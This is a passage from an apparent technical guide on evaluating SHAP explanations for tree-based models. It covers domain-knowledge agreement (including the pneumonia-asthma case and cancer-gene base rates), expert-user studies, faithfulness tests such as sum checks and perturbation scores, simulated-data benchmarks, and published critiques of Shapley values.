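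For two normal distributions with the same SD, a separation of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 SDs. This requirement is much stricter than the pairwise test. If the two features also vary independently, their order would reverse in about 3% of runs at that gap. In the earlier example, the gap had an SD of 0.08. If the two features were independent, each would have an SD of about 0.057 and their separation would be only 0.25. With 100 models instead of 25, Z would rise from 1.25 to about 2.5 and the test would establish the order. The separation would stay at 0.25, because more models make the average more precise but don't reduce the disagreement between individual models.

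The paper applied the measure to repeated runs of an explainer on one fixed model. SHAP scored a perfect 1 on two of its four datasets because its values were practically the same in every run. Exact TreeSHAP would also score 1 for any two features with different importances, including A and B in either blood test model. To learn whether the ranking is clear, the evaluator has to use retrained models instead of repeated runs.

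Even then, the measure ignores how two features' importances vary together. If one feature's importance is 10 in half the models and 20 in the rest, and another's is always 1 point lower, their smoothed distributions overlap heavily and the separation is low. But the first feature ranks higher in every model. The pairwise test uses the gap within each model, so it would detect the consistent order.

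Separability is more helpful for deciding where to cut a list. A variant of the measure tests only whether every feature in the top group is separated from every feature outside it, regardless of the order inside the group. For LIME explanations on a customer churn dataset, the top six features passed in about 60% of cases, while the top four passed in only about 30%. A list of six would be better for those explanations, because a cut after the fourth feature would more often divide features that weren't separated.

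## Comparing explanations with domain knowledge

Many SHAP studies test domain agreement by comparing the top features with published research or asking experts whether the features make sense. Good agreement is reassuring, but it can also occur when the explanation or the model is wrong.

### Two questions in one comparison

An expert's opinion of a SHAP plot mixes two questions: whether the explanation matches the model, and whether the model matches the world.

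| | The model is right about the world | The model is wrong about the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation matches the model** | Experts usually agree, but may object if their own beliefs are wrong | Experts can find the fault, unless they share the mistake |
| **The explanation doesn't match the model** | Experts may reject a sound model | The explanation may look sensible and hide the fault |

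An explanation can agree or disagree with domain knowledge in any of the four cases, so checking for agreement can't identify which case applies. For example, an earlier model predicted risk from fever alone, but conditional SHAP values gave cough 12 of the 40 points. A doctor who expects both symptoms to matter would prefer that explanation to the marginal one, which gives cough zero. But if the model is wrong to ignore cough, only the marginal explanation lets the doctor find the error.

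### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based system trained on the same kind of data learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

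The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia described the data correctly but contradicted medical knowledge, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

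The project went ahead with logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see its coefficient for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks contained.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model uses small trees to build a separate risk curve for each feature, then sums the curves and ten interactions between pairs of features. It predicted slightly better than a random forest (AUCs of 0.857 and 0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project's researchers hadn't noticed those two patterns, which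 may also result from earlier or more intensive treatment.

The curves are part of the model, so they are faithful to it. The asthma curve would have scored badly on agreement with domain knowledge, even though it was a correct explanation and its conflict with medical knowledge revealed how hospitals had treated these patients.

A bar chart of global importance would have hidden the conflict. Suppose a tenth of patients have asthma and a model lowers their predicted risk by 5 points. The SHAP value for asthma is −4.5 for these patients and 0.5 for everyone else, so its global importance, the mean absolute SHAP value, is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Asthma would have the same global importance in a model that raises their predicted risk by 5 points. A lung specialist would expect to see asthma on the chart and might approve of either model, so experts need to see the direction of each effect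 as well as its size.

### Association and cause

Whether the pneumonia model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. An insurer forecasting deaths under current practice needs the 5% figure, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 25% figure, which a model can't learn from records in which nearly all of these patients received intensive care.

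SHAP values show how a model's output depends on its inputs. The "interventional" in interventional TreeSHAP refers to changing those inputs, not to treating the patient. A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it, for instance because both have the same cause. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) gives the example of television sets. Countries with more sets per household may have longer life expectancy because both rise with national wealth. If a model relied heavily on television sets, SHAP would correctly give them a lot of credit, even though giving people televisions would not make them live longer.

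The same problem limits how well experts can repair a model. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, removes the effect, so that asthma neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. It calls this edit conservative because the true risk may be higher. Experts can tell from medical knowledge that the original direction is unsafe for treatment decisions, but estimating the size of the true effect requires causal evidence, such as an experiment or a careful analysis of who received which treatment.

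### Faults that other tests miss

The strongest argument for using domain knowledge is that it is often the only evidence from outside the dataset. The other tests would not have caught the asthma problem. Held-out patients from the same hospitals received the same intensive care, so the pattern would have improved predictions for them too. Models retrained on resamples of the records would probably have learned the same pattern in the same direction. But someone who knows how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could spot the problem immediately from the curve.

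Experts can also catch data-coding errors. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The model predicted high risk for very low and very high heart rates, but the predicted risk didn't change with heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues checked and found no recorded values in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered normal heart rates as 0. A doctor would know that a living patient can't have a heart rate of 0, but the training algorithm treated it as an ordinary number. Experts can recognize leakage too. In the earlier example of a pneumonia detector that relied on antibiotic doses, a doctor would know that most doses are given after the diagnosis.

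An explanation can help locate a fault in a model. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo gave a language model a description of Voleon, a hedge fund that uses AI for trading. The model assigned a probability of 64% to Voleon being a technology company and 14% to it being a finance company. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability and subtracted 0.20 from the finance probability. "Quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to the finance probability. Chen and Guo concluded that the model was insensitive to some financial terms and might need further training on financial text.

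However, experts can think of a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can affect activity, insurance and access to care. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may not be real. They propose training on other samples to see whether the second jump persists, which would be better evidence than a plausible explanation.

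### How much agreement to expect by chance

An explanation's agreement with domain knowledge is informative only if it exceeds what a meaningless explanation would achieve. Suppose 60% of the candidate genes in a cancer study already have a published link to cancer. A random list of 15 genes will contain about nine with a link, and about 9% of random lists will contain 12 or more. Finding published links for 12 of a model's top 15 genes is therefore only weak evidence that the model learned anything about cancer.

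The true base rate can be even higher. De Magalhães (2022), in *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer*, found that of 17,371 human genes with at least one paper in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, 15,233 (87.7%) had a paper that also mentioned cancer. Of the 4,186 genes with more than 100 papers, all but three had one. At a base rate of 87.7%, every gene would have a "link to cancer" in about 14% of random lists of 15 genes.

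A stricter definition of a cancer gene lowers the base rate. *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes* describes the dominant view that a few hundred genes drive cancer and the rest are bystanders. *A Boolean-based systems biology approach to predict novel genes associated with cancer* compiled 749 cancer-associated genes from curated databases and research articles, about 4% of the number of genes in de Magalhães's search.

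| What counts as a link to cancer | Base rate | Expected links in a random list of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any paper on the gene that mentions cancer | 87.7% | 13.2 |
| The example above | 60% | 9 |
| A place on the list of 749 genes | About 4% | 0.6 |

Three matches with the strict list and 13 matches at a base rate of 60% would each happen in about 3% of random lists, so they would be about equally surprising. The evaluator therefore has to choose the definition before seeing the top features.

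The random lists also have to come from the features the model could have used. In the cancer study by Hajjar and colleagues, many of the top genes had known links to cancer, but the models used at most 300 genes. Random lists for that study should come from the genes the models used, because the selection step may already have favoured well-known cancer genes.

Venet and colleagues showed how much a random control can change a conclusion. They compared each of 47 published gene signatures (sets of genes whose activity is supposed to predict breast cancer outcomes) with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. In data from 295 patients, 28 of the 47 signatures were not significantly better than random sets at predicting survival, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Even a signature of the effects of laughter after a meal was significantly associated with survival. Most of these associations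 came from how fast the tumour cells were dividing, which correlated with the activity of 58% of the genes measured. The study tested associations with survival rather than SHAP rankings, but a SHAP study that relies on published associations would have the same problem.

### Agreement judged after the result

*Shapley in Context* also illustrates the risk of judging agreement afterwards. Chen and Guo asked whether Shapley values for financial text agree with financial knowledge. In their largest experiment, GPT-5.2 scored the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. Chen and Guo treated the text under each risk heading as one feature and averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs. They had no independent raters and judged the agreement themselves, using reports from Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo and the shoe company Crocs.

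Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report received an average score of 10.0. Credit risks contributed 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors only 0.22. The bank collapsed in March 2023, though Wells Fargo, which also scored 10.0, did not. Chen and Guo concluded that the Shapley values had captured the main reasons for the collapse. But in describing it they emphasise rising interest rates, illiquid assets and a run on deposits, which are mostly market and liquidity risks. An expert ranking the risks in advance might well have put that category first, and the result would then have counted partly against the explanation.

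The low value for general risk factors is even weaker evidence, because Chen and Guo had instructed the model in their prompt to give generic risk statements a score of 0. They took the low value as a sign that the model identified generic statements and that the low Shapley values for these statements were correct, but the result largely reflects that instruction.

For Crocs, Chen and Guo compared the 2021 report with the 2020 report. Financial and accounting risks added 2.80 points and company strategy added 1.84, while risks from the economy subtracted 0.70. They linked the increases to an acquisition and the debt that came with it, and the decrease to the easing of the pandemic. These interpretations are plausible, but Chen and Guo made them after reading the reports and seeing the values, so it is hard to know which results they would have rejected.

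The paper also proves guarantees for text, similar to the earlier one for monotonic constraints. For example, if replacing a neutral word with "strong" never lowers the model's score, "strong" cannot get a negative value. But the model may still respond to "strong" differently than a financial expert would.

### A fairer test of domain agreement

The evaluator can avoid many of these problems by asking experts to write down their expectations before anyone sees the SHAP values. The experts should choose the features they expect to matter from the full list of candidates and say whether each should raise or lower the prediction. They should also say which results would make them doubt the model.

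Experts need to see the full list of features to judge whether an explanation includes the most relevant ones. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) asked people to rate written explanations based on TreeSHAP. It didn't ask them whether the explanations included the most relevant features, because they saw only the features that remained after selection. The study also randomised and balanced the order of the explanations so that neither type benefited from appearing first.

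Checking whether SHAP gives each feature's effect the direction an expert predicted is a stricter test than checking whether it picks out the features the expert named. An expert who guesses the directions of ten independent effects will get about five right on average, and has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. Real features are often correlated, so their directions are not independent and this calculation can overstate the evidence.

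A model trained on shuffled labels gives a better estimate of how much the explanations would agree with domain knowledge by chance. The evaluator randomly reassigns the labels among the rows, which breaks their connection with the features but preserves the correlations between features, then retrains the model and computes SHAP values with the same settings. The evaluator must also repeat any feature selection that used the labels, because otherwise the retrained model starts with features chosen using the real labels.

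The evaluator can repeat this 99 times and score every explanation against the experts' written expectations. If the real model scores higher than all 99 shuffled models, the probability of a result this good by chance is 1 in 100. The experts can also rate a smaller set of real, shuffled and random explanations, all in the same format, without knowing which is which. If they find the shuffled model's explanation as convincing as the real model's, their approval is weak evidence that the real model has learned anything.

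When the real explanation contradicts an expectation, the evaluator should first check whether it matches the model, using the tests in the next section. If it does, the evaluator should then ask how people recorded the data and treated the cases. The expert's belief may be wrong, but the asthma case shows why the evaluator should not conclude that first.

### Studies with expert users

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) measured how well explanations matched the features that fraud analysts consider important. For fraudulent transactions, TreeSHAP scored 2.15, LIME 2.05 and TreeInterpreter 2.21. The study reports higher agreement for the two tree methods than for LIME, but the 90% intervals overlap. TreeInterpreter scored at least as well as TreeSHAP, even though it uses Saabas's shortcut, which can split credit unequally between interchangeable features. Agreement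 with the analysts therefore did not reveal this known weakness.

All three methods scored only 1.22 to 1.28 on legitimate transactions, because the analysts considered all features similarly important when there was no fraud. The average score therefore depends on the share of transactions that are fraudulent. TreeSHAP would average about 1.69 if half were fraudulent and 1.31 if a tenth were, with no change in the quality of the explanations.

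Other studies have tested whether explanations help experts work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) measured how quickly and accurately three professional fraud analysts worked with explanations from the same three methods, applied to a type of random forest. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) also tested three analysts and added explanations from a makeshift method as a control. This control is useful because any explanation might change how people work, but three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

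Opinions of an explanation also depend on how it is presented. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under EU data protection law. One participant thought SHAP explanations helped people understand the model, two thought they might mislead, and others found the plots confusing. A low rating can therefore reflect a confusing chart rather than an incorrect explanation.

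The largest of these studies, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income, home loans and card fraud, with predictions from LightGBM or logistic regression. Participants saw the model's score, usually with a chart of the four largest Shapley values and a short written version. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

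The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, values above 1 mean higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, the comparison is with the average explanation.

| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: from background rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal: each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
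| Conditional: from rows similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual: from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could encourage automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine's advice). They also calculated standard measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, but better scores were not associated with higher confidence or clarity.

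The accuracy result does not rule out moderate effects. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 0.81 to 1.74. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be from about 66% to 80%.

The explanations were also approximations, because they came from neural networks trained to imitate Shapley values rather than from TreeSHAP. The networks recovered 84% of the correct top three features for the marginal version, 72% for the conditional and 63% for the counterfactual. The conditional and counterfactual versions had the lowest recovery rates of the eight versions but raised confidence the most, so confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation was correct.

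The study tests agreement with domain knowledge only indirectly. On four of the five datasets, fewer than one in seven participants reported knowing the subject. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the model from "truthfulness", by which they mean agreement with domain knowledge, but they assess truthfulness by whether explanations help people make decisions. They did not ask participants which features they expected to matter.

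Without those expectations, the study can't measure confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports an existing belief. An experiment could record each expert's expected features and first decision, then show either the model's real SHAP values or a version altered to match the expectations. The experiment would need to include cases the model gets wrong. If experts rated the altered version higher and caught fewer of the model's errors with it, that would be direct evidence of confirmation bias.

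## Testing accuracy against the model and against known answers

An explanation that looks sensible to experts may not be faithful to what the model computes. To test faithfulness, an evaluator can check that the SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's output, change the top-ranked features and see how far the prediction moves, or train a model on data simulated from a known rule and compare its explanation with that rule. Each test assumes something about what a correct explanation looks like, and some published failures of SHAP depend heavily on that assumption.

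### What the sum check can detect

The sum check tests local accuracy. Exact TreeSHAP values should pass it to within rounding error, so a larger discrepancy points to a mistake. For example, suppose an XGBoost model gives a patient a probability of 0.9, against an average of 0.5. In log-odds, the prediction is 2.2 and the average is 0. TreeExplainer's default SHAP values add up to 2.2, so an evaluator who expected 0.4, the difference between the probabilities, has mixed two output scales. The check also catches an average taken from the wrong background data and SHAP values changed after they were computed, such as those the outlier filter altered in the cancer study.

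However, the sum check can't show whether the credit went to the right features. For the two trees that tested fever and cough in opposite orders, path-dependent TreeSHAP gave 36 and 12 points, while interventional TreeSHAP gave 24 and 24. Both pairs add up to 48, so both pass, as would a program that gave all 48 points to whichever feature came first alphabetically.

To check how TreeSHAP divides a prediction among features, the evaluator can compute SHAP values directly from the Shapley formula for a small model. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, so 100 background rows require about 100,000 predictions per patient. Interventional TreeSHAP should give the same values when it uses the same background. It should also give exactly zero to any feature that no tree uses. Passing these checks shows that the software computes SHAP values correctly, but not that SHAP values are suited to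 the evaluator's question.

### Changing the top-ranked features

If a feature matters to a prediction, changing it should usually change the prediction. Perturbation tests use this idea to score a ranking of features. One common score is the prediction gap on important features (PGI). For a row x, it is

$$\text{PGI}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x'_k)-f(x)\bigr|$$

Here x′<sub>k</sub> is a copy of the row with random noise added to its k top-ranked features, and M is the number of features. A ranking scores well if adding noise to just the top few features changes the prediction a lot.

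Researchers usually estimate the expected gap by drawing many noisy copies. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid this sampling for tree ensembles by squaring the gap instead of taking its absolute value. A noisy row reaches a given leaf only if each feature on the path falls within a certain interval. The noise in each feature is independent, so the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities that each feature falls within its interval. Computing the expected squared gap requires these probabilities for every pair of leaves, so the running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. Random sampling with about the same running time typically had an error of 2% to 30%.

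Gajewski and colleagues also used the squared gap to rank features. Their method first picks the feature that changes the prediction most when noise is added to it, then the feature that adds most to that change, and so on. They compared this ranking with one by absolute SHAP value for XGBoost models of wine quality and Californian house prices. For models with up to 40 trees, the new ranking scored consistently better on squared PGI. For single trees, it scored better only when the test used enough noise.

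This is weak evidence against SHAP, because the winning method selects features using almost the same quantity as the test. That method's ranking also depends on the amount of noise. In the larger house-price model, it ranked a wider variety of features first than SHAP did when the noise was 0.1 standard deviations, but mostly the same feature first when the noise was one standard deviation.

The amount of noise matters especially for trees, because a prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. In the original fever-and-cough tree, with a fever threshold of 38 degrees, two coughing patients with temperatures of 38.2 and 39 both have a SHAP value of 30 for fever. With noise of 0.2 degrees, the first patient falls below the threshold 16% of the time, so the expected gap is 0.16 × 80, or about 13 points. The second patient's expected gap is practically zero. The test measures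 how close each patient is to the threshold, whereas the SHAP value compares the patient with the whole population.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a joint effect. For a patient with neither symptom, adding one leaves the prediction at 0, but adding both raises it to 80. PGI includes larger groups of features for this reason, but a test of only the top feature would show no effect.

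Like marginal SHAP values, perturbation tests rely on unrealistic rows. Independent noise can increase the radius of a cell nucleus while leaving its area unchanged. Drawing new values from similar real patients makes the rows more realistic, but the evaluator then has to decide how correlated features should change together, which is the same choice that separates marginal from conditional SHAP values. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that, with a suitable choice of perturbation, PGI can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score.

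### Simulated data with known coefficients

Simulated data seem to offer a firmer standard because the researcher writes the rule that produces the outcomes. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, generated 300 training rows with between 5 and 150 features. Each feature was equally likely to be continuous, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, or binary. The researchers multiplied each feature by a random coefficient between −10 and 10 and summed the results. Rows with a total above the median got an outcome of 1, and the rest got 0.

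They trained random forests, gradient boosting machines and XGBoost models, repeating each experiment 50 times. They ranked the features twice, once by global importance from path-dependent TreeSHAP and once by split gain. A feature counted as correctly ranked if its importance rank matched its rank by coefficient size. The table shows how often features were correctly ranked for XGBoost with five features.

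| Rank by coefficient | SHAP, original data | Gain, original data | SHAP, noisy data | Gain, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 44% | 46% | 44% |
| Second | 44% | 46% | 52% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 32% | 44% | 30% |

The models predicted well, with an average AUC of 0.926. SHAP put features in the right place more often than the 20% expected from a random order, but it left the feature with the largest coefficient out of the top three in 22% of runs. Across all features, the Spearman correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size was only 0.3 to 0.4, and it fell to about 0.2 as the number of features grew. Results were similar for all three kinds of ensemble.

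With 50 runs, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could produce SHAP's six-point lead over gain for the top feature. SHAP's third-place score rose from 30% to 44% after the researchers added noise, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

Yasodhara and colleagues also tested stability on four real datasets. In one experiment, they added noise to the inputs, trained a second model on the noisy data, and compared its ranking with the original model's. Their "low" noise had a standard deviation half that of each feature, which is large compared with most measurement errors. The experiment changed both the inputs and the model, so it can't show how stable one fixed model's explanations are.

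| Dataset | Rows | Features | Result for the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires | 517 | 12 | With low noise, correlations averaged about 0.5 for SHAP and 0.2 for gain |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | Low noise reduced stability for both; SHAP had no consistent advantage |
| Car fuel consumption | 406 | 7 | Low noise reduced stability for both; SHAP had no consistent advantage |
| Company finance | 2,716 | 892 | With low noise, correlations were 0.2 or lower for both |

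Another experiment kept the data fixed and repeated the search for model settings with a new seed. On the forest fire data, the rankings from the two searches had an average correlation of about 0.9 for SHAP and 0.6 for gain. SHAP also tended to be more stable on the other datasets, mainly with XGBoost. The company results come from only five repetitions because those models took long to train.

XGBoost's rankings on simulated data agreed perfectly when only the seed changed. To find out why, the researchers generated ten redundant features that predicted the outcome equally well. XGBoost gave all the importance to whichever feature came first in the table, regardless of the seed. This pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the columns, so the perfect agreement was a result of column order.

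### How exact SHAP values can fail the benchmark

In their accuracy test, Yasodhara and colleagues assume that a larger coefficient means a more important feature. But global importance also depends on how much a feature varies. They justify the assumption by saying that all the features have the same uniform distribution, but about half of them are binary.

In the true linear score, before the researchers turn it into a yes-or-no outcome, two features can be equally important by SHAP even though one coefficient is twice the other. A feature spread evenly from 0 to 1 is on average 0.25 away from its mean of 0.5, so a coefficient of 10 gives it a global importance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. A binary feature that is equally often 0 and 1 is always 0.5 away from its mean, so a coefficient of 5 also gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the binary feature's coefficient were 6, its importance would be 3 and exact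 SHAP values would rank it first, but the benchmark would count that ranking as wrong.

Rare binary features cause the opposite error. A feature that equals 1 in only 5% of rows and has a coefficient of 10 gets a global importance of 0.95, so it ranks below a uniform feature with a coefficient of 4, which gets 1.0.

These cases are common enough to affect how the results should be interpreted. In the five-feature simulation, exact SHAP values for the true score would rank the feature with the largest coefficient first only about 62% of the time, averaged over the random coefficients, feature types and binary thresholds. The XGBoost models scored 50%, which is not clearly worse than 62% given that there were only 50 runs.

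A better benchmark would compute SHAP values for the true score on the same rows and use the resulting global feature importance as the target. Even then, a mismatch could come from the model rather than from TreeSHAP, because a model trained on 300 rows may not have learned the true coefficients. To test the explanation alone, the evaluator needs a model whose workings are known, such as a tree built by hand.

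Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, which compares six explanation methods: three versions of SHAP, LIME, a local surrogate method (which fits a simple model around each row) and TreeInterpreter. They generated 24 two-feature datasets, varying the correlation between the features and the share of flipped labels. The outcome depended on both features in half the datasets and on only the first in the other half.

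The three versions of SHAP gave very similar explanations, but these matched the chosen correct answers poorly. LIME and the local surrogates gave too much importance to the unused feature, and TreeInterpreter was the most sensitive to flipped labels. Ayad and colleagues recommend avoiding LIME and local surrogates when a dataset has irrelevant features, and avoiding TreeInterpreter when the data are noisy.

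The study's correct answers are open to question, though. When the outcome depends only on the first feature, the study assigns that feature an importance of 1 and the second an importance equal to the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, the second feature should therefore get 0.9, even if the model never uses it. Interventional TreeSHAP would correctly give it zero and be scored as less accurate. The study also scales each explanation to add up to 1, while these two targets add up to 1.9, so no explanation could match both. When labels are flipped, the study multiplies the targets by the share flipped. The targets are therefore twice as large when half the labels are flipped as when a quarter are, even though flipping half leaves nothing to learn. The close agreement between the SHAP versions is easier to interpret, since all three estimate Shapley values, but it can't show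 that those values are the right ones.

### Credit for features that can't change the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can be wrong. They first made the case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), using a definition of relevance from logic. A set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no redundant members, and irrelevant otherwise.

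The original fever-and-cough tree contains a mild example. The tree predicts 0 for every patient without a cough, whether or not they have a fever. Yet for a patient with a fever and no cough, fever has a SHAP value of 10.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more troubling case. A tree predicts 1 whenever its first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it predicts 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. All four combinations are equally common, and the row to explain has both features equal to 1. The average prediction is 0.75. Knowing only the first feature gives 1, knowing only the second gives 1.25, and knowing both gives 1. The SHAP values are

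$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.75)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1.25) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.25$$

While the first feature stays at 1, it guarantees the prediction whatever the value of the second, but the second gets all the credit.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang checked how often such problems arise across all 65,534 non-constant rules that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer. In 99.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one row. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one row. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1.9% of the rules, and in about one of every 630 rows. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features.

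The main reply is that SHAP values don't measure relevance as the critics define it. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In the example of Létoffé and colleagues, learning the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned before the second feature and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after, so its SHAP value of zero is the average of two real effects. The value is zero only in some rows. When the second feature is 0, the first feature's SHAP value is 0.5 or −0.5. The critics ask instead which features guarantee the exact prediction. Their examples show that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still be relevant in that sense, and an evaluator should warn readers who might assume otherwise.

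Another reply is that the examples are artificial. Most of the possible rules on four features do not resemble the rules that models learn from data, so 61.7% is not an estimate for real tree ensembles. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that exact values are too slow to compute for many complex classifiers, and reports early experiments on publicly available classifiers that also found misleading values. The point about speed is weaker for tree ensembles because TreeSHAP makes the computation faster.

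The critics have also changed their position. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley values, as does *The Explanation Game* (2025). Their replacement value function assigns 1 to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 to any other set. With this function, the first feature in the two-feature example gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0.

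This replacement discards the size of each effect. Suppose a patient's risk is at most 40% without one symptom, at least 55% with it, and 95% with a second symptom as well. If the model classifies every risk above 50% as "high", the second symptom is irrelevant to a prediction of "high" and gets a score of zero, although a doctor would still want to know about it. For numerical predictions, the evaluator has to choose how large a change counts, and the result can depend on that threshold.

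Létoffé and colleagues compared how the new scores and SHAP rank features, using rank-biased overlap on the top five. For boosted trees on three datasets, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43. They conclude that the two methods have essentially no correlation, but for single decision trees the overlap was between 0.69 and 0.84. Low overlap also can't show which method is right, because the two were built to measure different things.

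*We need to explain our explanations* likewise finds that different valid versions of Shapley values answer different questions. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) add that it is debatable whether the axioms behind Shapley values are relevant to explaining models.

### The same SHAP value from opposite models

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a clinical trial study that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They prove that such inferences can fail badly.

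A small example shows why. Two trees predict risk from one feature, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Feature value | Risk in the first tree | Risk in the second tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |

Both trees have an average prediction of 15, so a patient with a feature value of 3 gets a SHAP value of 5 from either. Raising the feature to 4 increases the risk by 10 points in the first tree and lowers it by 10 in the second. The SHAP value therefore doesn't show whether raising the feature would increase or lower the risk.

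The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, the property behind the sum check. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both. If the class of possible models is rich enough, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any test based only on the attributions,

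$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Both quantities describe the worst case over all the models considered. If a test always recognises at least 70% of the cases where risk falls, then for some model where risk rises it must give the wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Random guessing that ignores the model does equally well.

The proof assumes that the model class includes continuous piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent. Tree ensembles produce steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, though the two trees above have the same problem. The experiments used only neural networks. On eight datasets, SHAP performed close to random guessing when used to tell which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Gradients, which measure the slope of the output at a point, sometimes did better on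 tabular data, but they don't help with tree ensembles, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

SHAP can still be informative about some models, because the theorem is a worst-case result. If the developers imposed a monotonic constraint, the direction of the effect is already known. In a linear model, a patient's SHAP value and distance from the average together give the coefficient. The theorem also limits only what someone can learn from the attributions, and an evaluator usually has the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. For the patient above, one extra prediction at a value of 4 answers the question.

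### AXE, a test without a correct answer

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. It needs neither a known answer nor artificial rows. For each row, AXE finds the k most similar rows using only the top n features in that row's explanation. It then predicts the model's output for the row from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The AXE score is the share of rows for which this prediction is correct.

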